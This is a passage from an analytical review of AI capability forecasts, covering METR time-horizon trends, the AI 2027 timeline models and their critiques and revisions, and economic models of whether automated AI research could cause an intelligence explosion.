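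The newer values come from a different suite, on which GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% higher. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage gives 310 minutes (5 hours 10 minutes). METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 2.3 times that, but Barry's lowest estimate, 5 hours 9 minutes, is about equal to it. Mythos Preview's horizon is three times the raised ceiling. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, but a value only has to be well above five hours to count against the sigmoid.

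Exponential forecasts based on the long-run trend were also too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives less than four hours for February 2026, or about six hours after the same adjustment. The fitted sigmoid would have been only slightly lower at that date. Opus 4.6 was far above both curves, but an exponential that is too slow still reaches 12 hours eventually, while a sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 minutes never does. Forecasters also underestimated time horizons without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra passed their median forecast for 2028 in 2026.

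The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title and still places the inflection in the past. It also calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI.

### Breakthroughs and the end of the trend

The failed ceiling does not refute the idea behind the product of sigmoids. Ge and colleagues argue that anyone who extends METR's trend is in effect predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, as reasoning did when gains from pretraining slowed. That remains plausible, and if they are right, whether the trend continues depends on whether research keeps producing breakthroughs. Their dates for the product are doubtful, though, because its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run trend until July 2026, and the newest AI systems had exceeded that trend months earlier.

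Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves more fairly. It fitted eight curves to the logarithm of the horizon and to three other measures of ability, using only data up to a cutoff date, and scored their predictions for the following six months. It repeated this as it moved the cutoff forward one observation at a time. On three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, growth had clearly sped up. The best forecasts across those three came from separate straight lines for systems with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning systems was two to three times as steep as the other.

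That result supports treating reasoning as a separate source of progress. It does not show whether progress from reasoning will plateau, because none of Epoch AI's eight curves was a sigmoid. Several superexponential curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the growth rate precisely. The reasoning split also had an advantage, because Epoch AI defined it after the change was visible.

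The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems. It comes from WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A steep trend for reasoning systems in these fields may therefore overstate progress elsewhere.

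Without a detailed account of what drives progress, a forecaster can fall back on how long the trend has lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), which uses Ge and colleagues' sigmoid as a cautionary tale, recommends Lindy's law. Under this rule, the median remaining life of a trend equals its age. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is

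$$P = \frac{s}{a+s}$$

Counting from 2019, AI's trend was about seven years old when the post appeared, so Lindy's law gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it would end within two years. Counting from the first reasoning system, in September 2024, the faster trend was only about 20 months old, and the same formula gives about 55%. Lindy's law therefore also depends on the choice of years.

The post's own example of air speed records fits the breakthrough account. Each new kind of engine improved until it reached its limits, and the record stopped rising when nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster engine. An engineer could have foreseen some of those limits from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what limits reasoning in AI systems.

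### If computation grows more slowly

Some causes of a slowdown are easier to forecast than breakthroughs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked the horizon to the growth of computation. In their forecasting model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computation. If computation for training and for experiments grows in step, both sources of progress slow down together, and

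$$\frac{d \ln h}{dt} = c \times \frac{d \ln C}{dt}$$

where *C* is all the computation a developer spends on research and training. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the constant *c* from OpenAI's record, in which both quantities had grown at steady rates. Halving the growth rate of computation then doubles the doubling time of the horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, which imply slower growth from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown begins.

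As a check, they looked at two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in computation but have similar training methods. If the theory holds, each tenfold increase in computation should multiply the horizon by a constant factor. Fitting a common slope to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction based on the Chinchilla equation. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest systems fell somewhat below the line. If returns to computation diminish in this way, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

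The theory treats computation as the only input to better algorithms, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by replacing researchers' labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast would no longer apply if such a feedback loop took hold. Including human researchers as a second input changes the result less. With their estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of computation would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

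Their starting trend is also out of date, since AI systems in early 2026 were well ahead of it. Suppose instead that the horizon grows from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 131 days, and that the growth of computation halves at the start of 2028. AI systems would still reach a horizon of one working month in June 2027, before the slowdown, but the slowdown would delay a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) from September 2028 to June 2029. With the 89-day doubling time, they would pass both thresholds before the end of 2027.

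## The AI 2027 timeline models and their revisions

The best-known forecast based on time horizons depends heavily on the feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues left out, in which AI systems speed up AI research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. The two forecasting models that accompanied it have since been publicly corrected and replaced, so readers can separate the effect of new data on a forecast from the effect of changing the model.

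### One story, two models and several opinions

In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. It must also use so little computation that 5% of the company's total can run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

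Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each ran the models with their own parameters, then gave an overall judgement that allowed for things the models left out. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also took part. The table gives median dates for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-extension model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
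| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In every model, 2027 was one of the most likely single years. Most of the medians (the years by which the chance reached 50%) were later because the distributions had long tails towards later dates. AI 2027 therefore depicts roughly its authors' most likely year rather than their median.

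The 2027 date did not originally come from the models. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, had held a median of 2027 for AGI since late 2022. He moved it to 2028 two months before AI 2027 was published, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuaded him.

### Extending the horizon

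The horizon-extension model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years of work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's figures of seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. They then added about four months for the AI system to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they have released.

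Lifland put 45% weight on a constant doubling time, 45% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% on each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. Their main argument for shrinking doubling times was that people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one is shorter by a fraction *g*, then *n* doublings take

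$$t_n = T + T(1-g) + \dots + T(1-g)^{n-1} = \frac{T}{g}\left[1-(1-g)^n\right]$$

As *n* grows, (1 − *g*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a total time of *T/g*. If *T* is four months and *g* is 10%, the total is 40 months. With the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic used for *T*, it is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 if the count begins in March 2025.

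The starting horizon affects only *n*, which hardly matters once (1 − *g*)ⁿ is small. The table shows the time needed to reach each requirement, before adjusting for cost or faster research.

| Start | Requirement | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 work months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 work years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
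| 15 nanoseconds | 10 work years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from 15 nanoseconds, AI systems would be 60 billion times further from the goal, but they would reach it only eight months later. Shrinking doubling times also make the requirement less important. Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements differ 80-fold, which changes the arrival date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than eight months if each doubling is faster than the last.

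### Adding up the gaps

Lifland placed more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model. It starts from the date when AI systems reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic thought this score roughly matched what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The model then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

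| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

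Most of these numbers are judgements about systems nobody had built. For the third gap, Lifland started from how much AI systems lose on RE-Bench when they cannot keep the best of several attempts, then adjusted the result twice by guesswork. The 80% interval ran from 0.8 to 45 months. The model's advantage is that it shows where people disagree. Compared with Lifland, FutureSearch expected less trouble from long tasks but three times as much from missing feedback.

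Both models then shorten the time to a superhuman coder by assuming that AI systems speed up research along the way. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and the simulation raised the speed multiplier gradually from about 1.1. It was meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed this bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about nine months too early.

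### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models and their code. Lifland checked it for factual errors, and he and Kokotajlo later paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes it uncovered. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the objections one by one in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

Much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve. It received 40–45% of the probability, but titotal found almost no reason to prefer it to the many other curves that grow faster than an exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that growth was accelerating because companies now release AI systems sooner after training them. If release delays have shortened, however, early systems existed longer before their release dates than recent ones did, so the true trend is flatter than the measured one, which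 counts against acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument, and Zvi agreed with titotal about it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still held that tasks become easier to extend as they get longer. titotal doubted this because far more tutorials and examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. Zvi thought that someone who can sustain a project for a year has already overcome most of the difficulty of sustaining one for ten, and that AI systems do not age or change priorities along the way. titotal calculated in reply that, on the median curve, AI systems go from tasks of 1,000 work years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, even before any speed-up from AI research, which the model includes separately. Computation, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so it is hard to see what would cause the improvement. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of function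 was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible.

A Reddit user exposed the model's insensitivity to its starting point by rerunning the simulation from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with constant doublings did respond to the change. Zvi agreed that something was wrong, since nobody would give AI systems that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work a 5.8% chance of producing a superhuman coder in 2025. But he did not think it mattered for a model that always starts at 15 minutes. Lifland replied that the chance of superexponential growth depends on the horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lower that chance as well. This is a fair defence of the April forecast, but it means that the choice of probability had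 to account for an effect of the starting point that the equation should have included.

The median curves fitted METR's past data poorly once they included the research speed-up, as titotal showed. Running the speed-up backwards also implied, absurdly, that algorithmic progress in 2022 had been much slower than it would have been without AI assistance, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped it up by 3–30%. The cause was a bug that Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed, and that a check against past data would have caught six months earlier. The model interpolated the whole speed-up multiplier, which let it fall below 1 in the past. Interpolating only the extra speed would have prevented this.

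titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. Both fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they could not validate every part of the model empirically and still include all the factors they considered important. Zvi thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, and that nobody had offered a better one.

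A related complaint concerned a graph in AI 2027 that showed METR's data lying along a superexponential curve. AI 2027 drew this curve separately from both models, making each doubling 15% shorter than the last so that the superhuman coder would arrive when the scenario required. Lifland later compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found it barely within their range. He accepted that the graph was a mistake. On a correct graph, new AI systems would have appeared slightly above the forecast instead of on it.

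As titotal pointed out, the simulation varied many parameters but kept the starting horizon and the 10% shrinkage fixed, even though the shrinkage was one of the model's most influential parameters. Zvi agreed and added that more uncertainty would make both very early and very late dates more likely. Lifland had already made the shrinkage uncertain in a revision dated May 2025, which titotal saw only after writing most of the critique.

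The most damaging finding titotal made about the benchmarks-and-gaps model was that its simulation never used the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters entered their own dates instead. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates, acknowledged that the write-up should have made this clear, and agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench.

The May revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the horizon-extension model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other model. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months to the first model and eight to the second. Making the shrinkage uncertain added about one month to each. The revision also let superexponential growth begin partway through a run and made this more likely as horizons lengthen. titotal considered this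 delayed start even harder to justify from data. The revised models still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo held that the critique had not overturned their claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. That claim is much weaker than a median of 2027, and it is compatible with titotal's own alternative curves, some of which reach the requirement by 2027.

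### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but as a function of effective compute (training computation times software efficiency) rather than calendar time. The projected horizon therefore grows more slowly if chip production or investment slows, and faster if AI systems speed up software research. The milestone also changed from a superhuman coder to a somewhat lower bar, an automated coder that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

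The project compared the two models by calculating when a superhuman coder would arrive in each, using Lifland's median parameters for both. The old horizon-extension model gave January 2027 with shrinking doubling times and September 2028 with constant ones. The new model gave December 2031. The project broke down the difference of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

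| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI systems before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | about 1 year |
| Computation for experiments counted as an input to research | about 1 year |

The breakdown traces only 0.6 years of the delay directly to new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. At least three of the five years came from changing the equations or fixing the code. For example, the old model had assumed, without the authors noticing, that doubling the speed of research permanently doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, as though new ideas never became harder to find. The authors say that better modelling moved their median more than new evidence did, and they put the overall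 shift at roughly three to five years.

An interval from the April simulation could not have revealed this, because every run contained the same assumption. Lifland's overall judgement did better. Lifland expected the models to contain unknown errors, and so put the superhuman coder in 2030 when the models gave 2027 and 2028. Lifland made a similar correction to the new model's forecast, moving the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

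The new model is still sensitive to the assumed shape of the horizon's growth. Kokotajlo found that assuming a constant doubling time, with all other parameters unchanged, delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the rate seen since 2024, the prediction became 2030.

Doubling times can also shrink after the automated coder is developed. The model represents "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI systems do all the research, better taste speeds up progress, which further improves taste. In AI 2027's models, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would again occur before a fixed date. With the new median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, so there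 is no such date. Doubling times still shrink in 38% of the simulations.

Several newspapers reported that the December model had postponed the authors' prediction. The AI Futures Project explained in January 2026 that the newspapers had compared the most likely year from April with a median from December. Kokotajlo's median for an AI system that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task had moved by less than such headlines suggested, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035.

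### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR responded to the AI Futures Model in early 2026 with a deliberately simpler model, which has eight parameters instead of 33. He objected that the larger model depended too heavily on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier.

Kwa's version drops the time horizon and does not separate coding from research taste. In his model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and human researchers concentrate on the rest. When AI does 90% of the work, for example, the same staff can get through ten times as much. Kwa chose conservative assumptions, and the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032.

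That milestone covers research as well as coding, so its date is consistent with an earlier one for the automated coder. The comparison suggests that very large effects within a decade do not depend on an infinite time horizon. It is weaker evidence for the exact year, because Kwa's model uses the same components and also assumes that more effective compute will keep automating more research.

### The revisions of 2026

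In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Measurements contributed more to this revision than before. METR had introduced its new suite, and results for systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

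But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if every doubling takes four months. Nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs, so this part of the shift was a judgement.

The AI Futures Project addressed the problem in August 2026 by adding two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *u₀* is the present uplift, *u\** the uplift at the automated coder and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

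$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, so the required level matters far less than it did with time horizons. The present uplift matters much more. If AI speeds up programmers by only 4% today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the wait is 44 months. Estimates of present uplift rest partly on self-reports by AI company employees.

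All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. But the methods are not independent, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and all three feed into one model with the same projections of computation and staff. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing the parameters for the full one.

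Their overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August. They also specified for the first time that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown, so the new medians are not quite comparable to the old ones. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast, found the model too confident and reduced its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

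### Grading the story

The authors also use AI 2027 as a forecasting tool by comparing its predictions with events. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. By August, the project put it at 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because the authors had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computation.

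The authors count from April 2025 and place the scenario's automated coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder takes 2.33 years and arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028.

The political predictions for mid-2026 fared worse. In the story, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. They also doubted that AI companies were as secure as the story describes.

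Even a good score on AI 2027's early predictions is limited evidence about its later ones. At 75% of the scenario's pace, August 2026 corresponds to about April 2026 in the scenario, 11 months before its superhuman coder. Most of the acceleration that AI 2027 predicts comes after that point, so it cannot yet be graded.

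## AI-driven research: when a steady trend hides acceleration

Most of the acceleration in AI 2027 comes from AI systems that improve AI research. Economists have described this feedback loop in equations simple enough to solve by hand. The equations show what would make progress fade, hold steady or explode, and why a steady past trend is weak evidence about which of these will happen.

### The return to research effort

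In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion would compress years of advances into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

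Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the growth equation behind this argument:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra labour helps, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is the return to research effort.

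While people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into steady exponential growth, at *r* times the growth rate of effort. The same software trend can therefore fit different values of *r*. If efficiency triples every year, *r* is 1 if research effort also triples, and about 1.6 if effort only doubles.

The difference appears once AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and

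$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta = \beta(r-1)$$

where *c* is a constant. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant. If *r* is above 1, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

Chan and colleagues' central values are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so *r* is about 1.39. When software quality doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2.01. Growth is then 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 24% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months.

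Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the equation breaks down. They instead calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if *r* stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. Li and colleagues describe an earlier example of such an infinity. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and their curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed because of factors their equation did not include.

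Nobody knows *r* precisely, which creates parameter uncertainty in these forecasts. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but another estimate has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted an illustrative distribution to that interval, which gave a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. Even among the cases with an explosion, 15% took more than five years to reach it.

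### Can research labour replace computation?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Tom Davidson with an early formal model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping researchers to far outperforming them. In Davidson's 2023 compute-centric simulation, AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks as the computation behind them grows, so progress can speed up well before full automation. The AI Futures Project's simulations have the same basic feedback loop.

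Anyone building such a simulation must decide how labour and computation combine, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. The equation above has labour as its only input. Whitfill and colleagues instead used only computation, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data. They wrote research effort as

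$$F = \left[\gamma K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\gamma)L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

*K* is research computation, *L* is labour, *γ* is the weight on computation, and *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. With *σ* above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce computation, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. With *σ* below 1, the available computation caps effort. If *σ* is 0.5 and the two inputs start equal and have equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double the effort.

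When labour can replace computation, the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1. When it can't, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

To estimate *σ*, they looked at how AI companies responded as computation became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards computation suggests that it is a good substitute for labour. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated *σ* at 2.58.

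Their second specification replaced raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, measured as its research computation divided by the computation used in its training runs. Computation had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so much that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of *σ* became −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore make an explosion look plausible under the first specification and close to impossible under the second.

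| Data and method | *σ* with computation as the input | *σ* with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different price for computation | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the last row is an exception. With the different price, the estimate from the first specification also falls slightly below 1, although its standard error of 0.10 means the true value could easily be 1.

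The second specification's better fit, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86, is a poor reason to prefer it, because it includes training computation as an extra variable and Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computation. They assumed it was one-third of training computation at every company in every year, so the number of experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Their estimates would not be affected if the true ratio were a different constant, but both could be distorted if it changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024.

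Choosing between the specifications requires knowing whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already let researchers extrapolate from very small experiments. That alone does not remove the bottleneck. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

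Other forecasting models put the bottleneck elsewhere. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In its model, better technology lets AI systems do more research per unit of computation and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the computation used for experiments, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu asked.

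Time can also be a bottleneck, since training runs can take three months or more. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay before each software improvement starts to help with research. In their equation, any delay, however short, prevents *A* from becoming infinite at a finite date. This reverses the earlier result, but growth still accelerates. With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so anyone who has to prepare for very rapid progress faces much the same problem as before.

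### A random date

Li and colleagues also replaced smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by 1 + *h*. If *r* is above 1, it also shortens the expected wait for the next one. The time until the explosion is then

$$\zeta = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{e_n}{q_0\rho^n}, \qquad \rho = (1+h)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *q₀* is the present rate of improvements, and each *eₙ* is an independent random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each improvement multiplies the rate by *ρ*, so later waits tend to be shorter. With this randomness, the threshold stays at *r* = 1, but the model gives a distribution of dates instead of a single date.

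The distribution of explosion dates depends heavily on the size of the improvements. When they are small, long and short waits average out, and the date is close to the one from the smooth equation. When each improvement doubles software quality, a few long or short waits determine the date. Li and colleagues kept initial average growth equivalent to a doubling time of 4.5 months and set *ε* to 0.39. With 1% improvements, the 90% range for the explosion is 15.5 to 17.9 months. With doublings, it is 9.7 to 31.9 months, with a 14% chance of an explosion within the first year.

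Waiting does not reduce the forecast's relative uncertainty. With doublings, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90% range is 2.1 to 7.1 times. An observer who knows every parameter and has watched the doubling time fall to one month still cannot tell whether two months remain or seven.

### How long before acceleration shows?

An observer who does not know whether progress is accelerating has a harder problem, because steady and accelerating progress at first produce improvements at almost the same rate. Random variation in the time between improvements hides the difference.

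Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell the two apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Let *ℓ* be the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, which equals *ε* ln(1 + *h*). For small *ℓ*, the number needed is approximately

$$n^* \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

For a 5% error rate, *z* is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. The cube root arises because the difference between the two cases accumulates. After *k* improvements, the logarithms of the two rates differ by *kℓ*, and each wait provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that difference. Over *n* improvements, these squares add up to a total proportional to *ℓ*²*n*³. The observer needs a fixed amount of evidence, so *n* must be proportional to *ℓ* to the power −2/3. If the acceleration per improvement is eight times weaker, the observer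 needs four times as many improvements.

For improvements of 1%, *ℓ* is 0.39 × ln 1.01, or 0.0039, and the formula gives 129 improvements, while the exact answer is 130. The observer would expect to see that many after 6.6 months, when progress is 1.66 times as fast as at the start, and would then have about ten months left.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Expected time until detection | Expected time left |
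|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

With doublings, progress is already more than 11 times as fast as at the start by the time the test becomes reliable. A steady-looking record could therefore hide acceleration until little time remains to respond. The applicable row is unknown because *h* has no direct counterpart in the data.

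The test also favours the observer. Any acceleration is present from the first observation, and the observer knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement as it arrives, and makes a single decision at the end. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues estimate, without proof, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough.

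The underlying growth model assumes that improvements are independent and never make software worse, that *ε* is constant, and that computation and data are unlimited. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

Real observers see product releases and papers, and cannot easily tell which contain a usable improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its AI systems, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. But outsiders can use evidence that the test leaves out, such as how much research AI systems are doing inside the companies.

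### The evidence from 2026

Most of that inside evidence comes from the companies themselves. Chan, Cunningham, Li and their colleagues relay most of the figures below, and the last one comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development at Anthropic that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision | about 1% in early 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
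| Approved code at Anthropic written by AI | low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
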